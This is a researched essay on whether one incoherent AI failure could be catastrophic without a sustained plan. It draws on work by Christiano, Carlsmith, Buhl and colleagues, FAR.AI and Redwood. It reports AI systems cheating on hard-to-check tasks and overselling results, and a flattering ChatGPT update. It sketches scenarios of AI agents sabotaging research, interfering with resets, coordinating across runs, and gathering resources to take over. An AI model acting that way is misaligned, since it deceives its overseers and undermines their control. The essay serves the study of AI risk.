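# Whether a single incoherent AI failure can be catastrophic without sustained goal pursuit

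## The dispute: does catastrophe need a plan?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of failure could cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, an AI system works for months to gain control. It gathers money and computing power, copies itself onto machines its developers don't know about, and finds another route whenever someone blocks it, until nobody can remove it. In the other scenario, an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid, or feeds information to the people who command a weapon, issues a single disastrous command without pursuing any goal before or afterwards.

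The months-long campaign would plainly be a catastrophe if it succeeded, so the dispute is about the single command. Some researchers hold that an AI takeover needs a long, coherent plan, so an isolated glitch cannot cause one, even if an attacker provokes it. Others reply that one wrong action is enough if the system has destructive permissions or controls critical machinery. The answer affects where safety work should go. If catastrophe needs a plan, safety researchers should look for hidden or emerging goals and can mostly leave glitches to product engineers. If it does not, even a system with no lasting goals needs tight limits on what it can access and control.

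### Terms and a scale of harm

An *incoherent failure* is a harmful output or action that serves no goal the system keeps pursuing before or after it. Some experimenters use a similar term more narrowly, for the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. *Sustained goal pursuit* means taking many actions over time toward one aim and adjusting them to obstacles. An incoherent failure can happen by chance, or it can be caused by an *adversarial input*, one that a person or program has chosen to make a model fail.

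An AI system's failure can be incoherent and still serve someone else's purpose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), describes a clear case involving KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The opponent pursued an aim throughout each game, but KataGo's blunders served no aim of its own. Much of the dispute is about cases like this.

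"Catastrophe", like "coherent", needs a careful definition, and four levels of harm are enough to distinguish the cases. The first is harm to one organisation, such as a company that loses its records. The second is harm to a region or a sector, such as a blackout across several states or hospitals everywhere losing their computers. The third is global catastrophe, with deaths or destruction on a world scale. The fourth is permanent loss of human control, which includes *takeover*, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back.

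Published scales set different thresholds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks on five steps from negligible to catastrophic. The top step began at more than 1 million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. It would therefore include both a software fault that cost the world economy more than USD 100 billion but killed nobody and a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody could dislodge. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that such a regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. This result cannot settle whether a glitch could end human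 control, because a glitch might reach the financial threshold without coming close to ending human control.

### The argument that it does

The sceptical argument has no single canonical text. Assembled from the people who have made parts of it, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A takeover takes many steps. The AI has to gain access and resources, escape notice, and overcome the people who resist.
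2. The steps have to fit together. Later ones build on earlier ones, and opponents try to undo them along the way.
3. Errors that serve no continuing goal fit together only by luck, and the luck required grows with every step.
4. An attacker can provoke an error, but provoking one does not give the system a goal of its own, so the next step does not follow.
5. Therefore an incoherent failure, whether it comes from chance or from an adversarial input, will not amount to a takeover.

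The conclusion covers only the most severe outcomes. Extending it to "no catastrophe of any kind" requires the further premise that ordinary safety engineering keeps any single mistake well short of global harm. People who find the numbered argument convincing often seem to accept this premise too, though it needs its own support.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has carefully set out what lies behind premises 1 and 2. The second essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* lists conditions that an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way that loss-of-control scenarios describe. It must be able to make plans and choose between them. Its behaviour in the case at hand must actually come from such planning, since a language model that can plan might still produce an output without doing so. The plans it considers must include some that involve going rogue. It also needs "adequate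 execution coherence", meaning that its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses now. According to Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the plan fails if the AI later takes up a contradictory priority, much as a person might resolve to go to the gym every day and then not go.

He also requires that the AI be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it would not have the time.

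An isolated glitch meets almost none of these conditions. But this gives a sceptic only limited reassurance, because Carlsmith presents them as conditions for *power-seeking*, not for great harm in general, and he expects developers to bring most of them about on purpose. AI companies are trying to build systems that can run a week-long software project or a company, and such systems have to plan, act on the plan and stick to it. On his account, the incoherence that protects people also makes the product worse, so developers have a reason to remove it.

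A cruder version of the argument appeared in an online exchange in April 2026. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) complained that the AI systems he worked with oversold their results, played down problems and fairly often cheated on tasks whose results were hard to check. A commenter found this reassuring in a way, and asked how a "conspiracy of lazy minions" could succeed. The commenter argued that any takeover would involve a large conspiracy among AI agents, that no conspiracy in history had succeeded with participants this careless, and that hardly anything in the real world is as easy to check as software.

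Greenblatt replied that his worry about takeover concerned systems far more capable than those of the time, and that the systems of the time already tried extremely hard on difficult tasks when success was easy to verify. The second point seriously weakens the commenter's case. A system that botches work because it lacks the ability will also botch a takeover, but one that botches work because its training rewarded the appearance of success may already have the ability, and its sloppiness could vanish on any task where it can appear to succeed only by succeeding. Greenblatt implied that the systems of early 2026 fell partly into each category, and observers who see only the bad work cannot easily tell which cause is responsible.

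An AI company employee in the same discussion made a milder claim. The employee wrote that the faults Greenblatt described come from learned heuristics and involve no active strategy, so they are easier to detect than strategic misalignment and less likely to cause harm beyond making the systems less useful. The employee did not think strategic misalignment was very unlikely in more capable future systems. This comparison covers systems doing ordinary work, however, and the same bad heuristic could do more harm in a system that can open the valves of a chemical plant than in a coding assistant.

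Perhaps the most telling support for the sceptics comes from FAR.AI's essay on the attack on KataGo, which argues that adversarial inputs are a grave problem for AI safety. FAR.AI put the chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy and society at only 20%, with a 45% chance of a solution afterwards and 35% that it would never come. Even so, under the heading "Incompetent adversarial examples", FAR.AI accepts the objection that a system is unlikely to endanger humanity through mere incompetence, and agrees that one should not expect AI systems to cause catastrophic harm as a direct result of an adversary exploiting them. It worries instead that a capable, misaligned AI might exploit the helper systems that developers use to train and check it, or that a well-meaning but exploitable AI might fail to hold such an adversary in check. In both cases the danger comes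 from a different system that does pursue a goal.

The concession carries weight because it runs against the interest of the people who made it. But they call it a "basic intuition" and offer no argument for it, and other passages in the essay seem to conflict with it. They count adversarial robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. That definition would have little point if exploitation could never cause catastrophe. They also write that an AI's good intentions are not sufficient if someone can trick it into acting against human interests, and they name nation states as likely attackers. These passages can be reconciled with the concession if the attacker supplies the plan in the nation-state case, but the concession then covers much less than it first appears to.

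The fullest statement of the further premise, about harm short of takeover, comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's approach to preventing "severe harm", meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. One of their four risk areas is "mistakes", in which an AI produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without knowing that it would. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They judge severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper, because a mistake involves no adversary. They expect testing and other standard practices, which have already made severe harm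 from human error extremely unlikely, to work about as well on machine errors. They grant that severe harm from human error is rare partly because the bar for severe harm is so high.

The analogy with human error is reasonable, but it relies on grid operators making somewhat different mistakes at different times, whereas thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake in the same minute. The analogy also doesn't cover errors that an attacker provokes, because the engineers achieved their good record when nobody was searching for inputs that would make the operator fail. Shah and colleagues recommend four remedies for mistakes: more capable systems, automatic checks on the safety of actions, staged deployment, and not deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. Their low estimate therefore depends in part on people following that last recommendation.

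### The reply: one wrong action can be enough

People who reject the sceptical argument can accept that a takeover takes many steps. They can still say that the number of steps is a poor guide to harm in a *high-stakes setting*, where a single action can lead to a catastrophic outcome. (In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions don't matter much, and developers can correct errors by retraining before the harm adds up.) FAR.AI's essay illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose reward is +1 for reaching its destination, −10 for crashing and, through a flaw in the reward model, +3 for circling the block whenever it passes road signs on which someone has placed certain stickers. An attacker with stickers can make the car go round in circles, which is annoying but kills nobody. If the last two numbers were swapped, so that the stickers made crashing worth +3, the same kind of attack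 would kill people, even though the car's behaviour would be no more coherent.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, made the reply in general terms. He wrote that by deploying AI in self-driving cars, surgical robots, policing, critical infrastructure and weapon systems, society is creating situations in which an error by a user or in the software could have catastrophic consequences. His argument does not require the machine to have a goal. Dietterich drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) followed the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued that a sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops cannot avoid catastrophic accidents altogether. Dietterich concluded that the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, one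 that assumes it can fail in ways it has not yet seen and that are too rare to learn about from experience. Because his list includes both surgical robots and weapon systems, "catastrophic" must cover anything from the death of one patient to something far larger, and he does not say how often a single error would cause harm on the larger scale.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that a society can fail, learn and improve with most hazards, but that existential risks threaten permanent failure and so "cannot be tolerated even once". A sceptic can accept this point about how bad one failure would be and still deny that one wrong action could be its whole cause. The paper's remedies are more relevant to the dispute. Redundancy removes single points of failure, and separation of duties ensures that no one agent can control or misuse a system alone. Engineers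 would have little reason to build in either if one action could never do great damage, but where both are in place and working, the one-action scenario is much less plausible.

Some members of the panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted gave a more technical version of this reply. One anonymous expert, writing about security holes in AI systems, considered catastrophe unlikely but plausible, either through critical services and the computers that run physical machinery or through the compromise of widely used software. Another warned that linking several unpredictable AI systems and giving them more permissions risks cascading effects across everything connected to them. These are individual opinions, and the panel's totals are little help in checking them. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, the highest figure among the five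 risks they rated most severe, but that category combines deliberate misuse, misaligned systems and plain malfunction, so nobody can tell how much of the figure comes from accidents.

A sceptic may suspect that an AI would need a plan to reach a position where one action matters so much. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that superintelligent systems are likely to end up in control of important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act on their part. MIRI fears what such a system would then do on purpose, which puts it on the side of coherent danger, but its observation supports the one-action reply at least as well. If people hand over the grid, the payment system and the dispatch of repair crews for convenience, they will have taken most of the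 steps in premise 1 themselves before anything goes wrong.

The evidence is fairly plain that AI agents make serious errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques can reduce failure rates but that even leading agents remain unreliable enough to pose risks in many uses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over two years of releases had brought only small gains in reliability. They measure separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the breach is, then multiply the two to get a risk score. They keep that score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average. They did not test adversarial attacks, and their results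 show how often and how badly agents fail at benchmark tasks, not whether anyone has given such an agent access to something that could kill a million people.

### Many steps against one

Simple arithmetic shows why each side finds its position obvious. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and a system with no plan has a 1% chance of taking each one by accident. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A billion opportunities would raise that only to about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. The 1% is also a high estimate, since each step has to go wrong in one particular way and most errors would not advance a takeover.

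If a single action is enough, and each action has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being the fatal one, the chance of getting through n independent actions safely is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. For a billion actions this is about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one fatal action. A tenfold improvement in reliability, to 10⁻¹⁰ per action, lowers that chance to about 9.5%, and another tenfold improvement lowers it to about 1%. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point with a simplified model in which existential catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate. In their model, each added "nine" of reliability, as in the move from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts the probability of permanent failure tenfold and makes a civilisation last ten times as long on average.

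Aviation uses a one-in-a-billion standard, strict as that may sound for a machine. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Because that target is per hour rather than per action, an AI agent that acted once a second with a fatal-error rate of 10⁻⁹ per action would not meet it. The agent would average 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ fatal errors per hour, which is 3,600 times the aviation target.

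None of these inputs is a measurement. What the two results depend on most heavily is independence, and it fails on both sides.

In the ten-step case, the probability is far higher than 10⁻²⁰ if something makes all the steps more likely together. Suppose that once in 10,000 runs a common cause is present that makes each step 90% likely. The chance of all ten is then at least 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 10¹⁵ times larger. A goal inside the AI is one such common cause, and this is the sceptics' point in numerical form, since a plan makes unlikely steps happen together. Other possible common causes are an attacker who steers the system at every step and a false reading that every later decision relies on. A *cascade*, in which a fault in one part overloads or disables other parts in turn, has a similar effect without anyone in the chain pursuing a goal. If the first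 step has a 1% chance and each later step has a 50% chance given the one before, all ten happen with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. But a cascade spreads only along physical or institutional connections. It can black out a region, but it is hard to see how it would produce the particular steps that would put an AI in charge.

In the one-action case, dependence between failures can make disasters rarer but larger. Copies of one model share faults, and engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when a shared fault makes many components fail together. Suppose the billion actions come in groups of 1,000 that always succeed or fail together. There are then a million independent chances of failure instead of a billion, so the probability of any failure falls from 63% to about 0.1%, but when a failure happens, 1,000 copies fail at once. The expected number of fatal actions is still one. The grouping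 might be welcome if the harm stays inside one organisation, but a thousand simultaneous failures can overwhelm repair crews and backup systems that could have handled them one at a time.

Adversarial inputs also change the calculation, because an attacker does not sample at random. If one input in a billion triggers the fatal action and someone can find that input, the relevant probability is the chance that they find and use it. An attack can also carry over between models. FAR.AI reports that the opponent trained against KataGo, with no further adjustment, won about 3% of its games against two other Go programs, which is a low rate but better than human professionals manage. Shared errors can also weaken safeguards. A second system that must approve each action and wrongly approves 1% of fatal ones would lower the 63% to about 1%, but only if its errors are independent of the first system's,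 and a second copy of the same model could easily make the same errors.

The count of actions should include only those taken where a fatal option is open. A billion emails drafted by an assistant add nothing to the total, however poor the assistant, because drafting them offers no opportunity for a fatal action. The two sides' factual disagreement is over how common and how well defended the places with such opportunities are. Sceptics think that they are few and well defended, or that none exist at the upper levels of the scale, in which case the chance per action is zero and taking more actions does not raise the risk. Their opponents think that people are building more of them.

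### What to ask of a case

Both sides cite cases, and it is easy to count a case for the wrong side. An agent that wipes a company's records in seconds is good evidence that a failure without a plan can do serious harm, but not that such a failure could end human control. It therefore helps to check which of the four levels of harm a case reached and which level the person citing it means.

We should also ask who or what supplied the remaining steps. In the power-grid example from Shah and colleagues, the agent gives one bad instruction. The operators had given it control, someone had left the line in need of maintenance without recording it, and the physics of the grid caused the outage. The result is harm to a region. It would lead to a takeover only if some person or system exploited the blackout, which would require a plan. In other cases the missing steps might come from an attacker,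 from officials who act on a false alarm, or from thousands of copies with the same fault. If the AI system itself supplied the steps and adjusted them to obstacles, that is sustained goal pursuit, even if the individual steps were clumsy.

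## Christiano's low-stakes setting: how much one decision can cost

In April 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a new way to divide up his field, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. He had a different purpose in mind, but his proposal also states the dispute over single failures in mathematical notation. Researchers often split alignment into outer alignment, finding an objective worth training a model on, and inner alignment, making sure the model pursues that objective reliably, even on inputs unlike any in its training. Christiano wanted to work on the objective first, but he found this split too vague because it doesn't specify how good the objective has to be or on which inputs.

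So Christiano split the problem by stakes instead. One part is alignment in a low-stakes setting, where only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. The other part is handling catastrophes. He started with the first partly because he could define it, while he did not quite know how to formulate the second. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took up the second part in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, where the aim is to avoid the worst failures rather than to do well on average.

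The low-stakes assumption concerns an AI system's surroundings, so a developer can defend it by pointing to limited permissions and slow procedures without knowing anything about the model's goals. It is still demanding because, as Christiano wrote, it requires all the AI systems in the world to be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from humans, so it excludes a fast takeover.

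### The definition in symbols

Suppose an AI receives a sequence of inputs and gives the outputs y[1], y[2], ..., y[T]. Christiano's definition uses four quantities.

- U[t](y) is the expected value of the future if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way at every later step.
- ρ (rho) is a bound on the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs. It is the most that one choice of output can cost.
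- k is the latency. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k, so a mistake may recur for about k decisions before training corrects it.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "at most some constant times", and the examples below ignore the constant. Learning theorists call the gap between the two totals *regret*.

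The definition of U assumes aligned behaviour after step t. An aligned system would not build on the mistake and would try to repair the damage, so ρ measures the harm a single failure can do without follow-through. If an AI cancels a delivery and can rebook it a minute later, U barely falls. If it vents a tank of toxic gas beside a town, U falls sharply, because aligned behaviour afterwards cannot bring back the people killed. The sceptics claim that ρ is tiny when the value at stake is human control of the future, while their opponents claim that it can be large, at least for harm less severe than losing that control.

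A large ρ does not by itself show that a catastrophe can happen without sustained goal pursuit, because U[t] depends on the state of the world just before the output. The last move in a year-long scheme may cause a total loss even though it is a single output. We would still need to know whether the world could reach that state without the scheme.

The definition also gives an exact way to divide up the blame for a loss. Let y\*[t] be the output that an aligned model would give at step t. The loss from that decision is then U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). Because U assumes alignment afterwards, giving the actual output at step t is worth the same as reaching the next step and giving the aligned output there:

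U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1])

When we add up the losses over all T steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves the value of aligned behaviour throughout minus the value the system achieved, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. None of those exceeds ρ, so even a system that chose the worst output every time could lose at most ρT.

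### Two worked bounds

In this example, the total value at stake is 1, the latency k is 1,000 and the number of decisions T is 10⁸, so √T is 10⁴.

If ρ is 10⁻⁹, the bound is 10⁻⁹ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or 1% of everything at stake. Without retraining, the worst possible system could lose 10%, since ρT is 0.1. Retraining therefore lowers the maximum loss tenfold, and the rest of the protection comes from the small ρ. At most ρk, or one millionth of the total, can be lost before retraining.

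If ρ is 0.1, the same formula gives 0.1 × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10⁶, which is a million times everything at stake. The loss can't exceed the total anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ten of the worst decisions would lose everything, and the latency allows a thousand. Faster retraining would not fix this, because even with k = 1 and a single decision the bound is 10% of the total.

The formula is loose when the latency is long. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day and is retrained monthly has a latency of 3 million decisions. With ρ at 10⁻⁹, the bound is then 30 times the total value, which is useless because a 10% bound already holds for any system. Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a tighter result for learning with delayed feedback, in which regret grows with √(kT) instead of k√T. This lowers the bound for monthly retraining to about 1.7%, and the bound in the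 original example from 1% to about 0.03%. For ρ = 0.1 and a latency of 1,000, the tighter bound is still more than 30,000 times the total value.

These figures also depend on what we count as "the total value at stake". A deployment can be high-stakes at the first level of the severity scale, where one error may ruin a company, and low-stakes at the third. In addition, ρk√T grows with T. Christiano noted that it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision falls. But the share of value lost falls only if the value at stake increases with the number of decisions.

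The failure at ρ = 0.1 reflects a problem that extends beyond Christiano's formula. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual goal of letting regret grow more slowly than T rests on an implicit assumption that catastrophe is impossible, because a learner can make any number of serious mistakes as long as the average loss per step tends to zero. They replace the sum of payoffs with a product. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the overall probability of avoiding it. If one of a million payoffs is 0 and the rest are 1, the average is 0.999999 but the product is 0.

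They then prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the learner's added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero. The learner does this without trying dangerous actions, whereas ordinary trial and error works only if the learner can survive its mistakes.

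### Why retraining handles glitches when stakes are low

Engineers worry about glitches largely because the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained on, which they call distributional shift. A model that reads invoices well may misread a new form that a tax office introduces in January. In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to foresee the new form. The system gets some forms wrong, people label the mistakes, the developers retrain it, and the error rate on the new form falls. If the developers correct the fault within one latency period, the total loss from it is at most ρk. The system may go wrong again when the next unfamiliar form arrives, but the loss will again be small.

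This is why Christiano thought that low stakes reduce the problem mostly to finding a good objective. Whether a failure is incoherent matters very little in this setting, because retraining penalises bad outputs whether or not a goal produced them. This holds only if the training signal scores those outputs as bad and nothing irreversible happens before retraining.

The mathematical support comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound for online gradient descent, in which the learner repeatedly nudges its settings in the direction that would have reduced its latest loss. Let D be the greatest distance between any two possible settings and G the steepest slope that any loss can have. If each nudge has size η times the slope, the standard argument gives

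regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term comes from starting far from the best setting and shrinks with larger nudges, while the second comes from overreacting to each new example and grows with them. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances the two and gives GD√T, the source of the square root in Christiano's target. In Hazan's version, the nudges shrink over time, so their sizes can be set without knowing T in advance, and the bound becomes (3/2)GD√T.

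The theorem holds even if each loss function is completely different from those before it, so in this idealised case it covers an opponent who picks the inputs to cause as much trouble as possible. But regret is measured only against the best single setting in hindsight. If the opponent's inputs leave no setting that does well, regret can be low while losses are high.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem requires a convex loss, meaning that for any two parameter settings, the loss at their midpoint is no higher than the average of their losses. Neural network losses aren't convex. Swapping two of a trained network's internal units, along with all their connections, leaves its function and loss unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks usually produces a network that computes a different function and has a higher loss. When the loss isn't convex, a learner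 can get stuck at a poor setting where every small change increases the loss.

Christiano conceded that he could not prove a bound for neural networks, but he still expected one to hold roughly. He argued that if training can't find the best settings, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He added that every experiment he knew of was broadly consistent with the theory and that he would revise his view if the evidence changed. One reader doubted the comparison, because the real alternative to deploying the AI might be a human or a different kind of system, which could do better than any model this sort of training finds.

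Some of the later evidence is unfavourable. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, although the tasks had become no harder. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with a standard reinforcement-learning method. It did well until the floor's friction changed, and it adapted worse and worse to each later change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Developers have used the same reinforcement-learning method to train language models on human feedback.

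The remedies are fairly simple. Penalising large weights helped in many cases, and continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units kept the networks able to learn. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that much of the damage comes from abrupt switches between tasks. When they blended each task into the next on four benchmarks, the networks stayed able to learn for longer. If this result carries over to large deployed models, retraining should cope better with slow drift than with sudden changes, such as an attacker discovering a new trick. Neither team tested such models, and Dohare and colleagues noted that a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive.

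In practice, they also observed, developers usually freeze a model's weights before release and train a new model from scratch when they have substantial new data. This avoids the degraded networks seen in the experiments but causes a long delay. Developers can sometimes act faster by withdrawing an update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to ChatGPT on 25 April that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Three days is quick, but k is measured in decisions, and a popular chatbot makes a great many in three days.

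### When the training signal is wrong

Everything so far assumes a perfect objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for an imperfect one. If the training signal leaves the system making mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term grows in proportion to T and does not contain k, so faster retraining cannot shrink it. In the first worked example, an ε′ of 1% adds a loss of 0.1% of the total value to the existing 1%. The two terms are equal at 10¹⁰ decisions, and beyond that the faulty signal adds more to the bound than the retraining delay does.

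OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of such a fault. From GPT-5.1 on, the company's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that was meant for a "Nerdy" personality and accidentally favored these creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Training multiplied the error because the reward signal scored it as good behavior, so people had to notice the odd behavior and remove the cause.

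Goblins are easy to notice, but Christiano's own warning about low stakes concerns errors that people can't recognise. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision in that world is a disaster, but AI could still cause enormous trouble if humans didn't understand what it was doing. The situation would get worse through small changes that the people who could have objected didn't understand.

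Later writers have developed similar scenarios. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which a superintelligent system triggers directly, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions amplify each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI development can itself pose an existential risk. It cites Kasirzadeh's account, in which society slowly loses its resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

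This complicates the argument on both sides. Slow decline of Christiano's kind can happen without a plan, but only if errors tend in the same direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to average out in training, whereas a consistent bias accumulates. An AI with a hidden aim could produce that bias, and so could a badly chosen reward. In Kasirzadeh's account, however, the triggering event might well be a single incoherent failure. Each small loss of resilience makes the next mistake more harmful, so ρ can rise while every decision still looks minor. Developers who established that ρ was small at deployment would have to keep checking.

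### A hundred harmless preconditions

Alek Westover, in notes on Christiano's proposal, raised a case that seems to fit neither half of it. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when a hundred preconditions are all met, and meeting any one of them does no harm by itself. Westover wondered whether to count each precondition as already harmful, classify the whole case as a high-stakes failure, or treat it as something else.

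Under Christiano's definition losses add up, so if a hundred decisions together lose a total value of 1, at least one of them loses 0.01 or more. With k = 1,000 and T = 10⁸, a ρ of 0.01 gives a bound of 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. How the loss divides among the hundred decisions depends on what would happen if the AI behaved well after each one. If the conditions are harmless until the last one is in place, the first 99 decisions lose nothing and the hundredth loses everything. If each condition makes it more likely that chance or some other actor will complete the set, the loss is spread more evenly. In either case the setting is high-stakes by the formal test, even though an inspector who looked at the first 99 decisions might find nothing wrong with any of them.

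An incoherent system would have to meet all hundred conditions by accident, which is the sceptics' argument about many steps again. Whether it could depends partly on whether the conditions last. A system that errs often enough will eventually meet them all without a plan if each one stays in place once met. If someone regularly resets them, the system has to meet all hundred between one reset and the next.

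Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, base their proposal on this kind of count. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a datacentre with no outside connection. It does one to two weeks of human labour in perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the datacentre. They look most closely at the danger that the agent sabotages the research. They write Z for the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run. If it takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions per run, which is well below a Z of 100 but above a Z of 5.

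Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it can, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. They also list ways the count could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model. They say the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where they expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be. One reader of Christiano's proposal later thought existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, but Buhl and colleagues judge that their own low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques.

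### Coherence and stakes vary separately

Coherence describes how a system behaves over time, and stakes describe how much one action can do in the system's surroundings. Either can change without the other, so both coherent and incoherent systems can operate in low-stakes or high-stakes settings. Engineers could move a glitchy image classifier from a photo album to a weapon without altering the classifier, and a scheming agent would still be scheming inside a sealed datacentre.

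| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Incoherent failure** | A chatbot scatters goblins through its answers. | An autonomous weapon misidentifies one target and fires. |
| **Sustained goal pursuit** | A research agent in a sealed, regularly reset datacentre tries throughout its run to slip a false result into its paper. | An AI gathers money and computing power for months, then disables the controls that could have stopped it. |

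Only the goblin example comes from a real incident. The research agent belongs in the low-stakes column only if the datacentre is as secure as Buhl and colleagues assume. If the agent can get out, the same behaviour belongs one cell to the right.

The flattering ChatGPT update is harder to place. OpenAI wrote that it "aimed to please the user", which sounds like a goal, but a habit of agreeing with people need not involve adjusting to obstacles, so the update falls somewhere between the two rows. Its column depends on whether we consider harm to society or to one user. The episode was low-stakes for society as a whole, since OpenAI could end it within days by withdrawing the update. But a single answer could have led a user into an impulsive decision with serious consequences, which withdrawing the update would not have undone.

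## Redwood's injury filter: training a system never to fail once

Retraining a system after a mistake works when no single mistake does much harm, but when one could be disastrous, developers have to prevent the first one. Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment, tested whether training could achieve this. Christiano had suggested the project, and Daniel Ziegler led it.

The team needed a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and chose injuries in fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury to any character. The team originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, would never break this rule, whatever story it received.

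Ziegler and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes reliability problem by a measure of how well the system does its ordinary job on average and a kind of failure that it must not commit even once. They assume that developers can safely recognise the failure during training, but that checking every output in deployment would cost too much. People might look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not at hundreds of millions, so a trained model has to do the checking. The first assumption sets aside Christiano's worry about errors that people can't recognise, so that the team could study rare failures in isolation.

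### How the filter worked

The system used a generator with 2.7 billion parameters to write continuations and a much smaller classifier to score each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the continuation and drew another, repeating until one passed. A continuation that passed despite containing an injury counted as a catastrophe.

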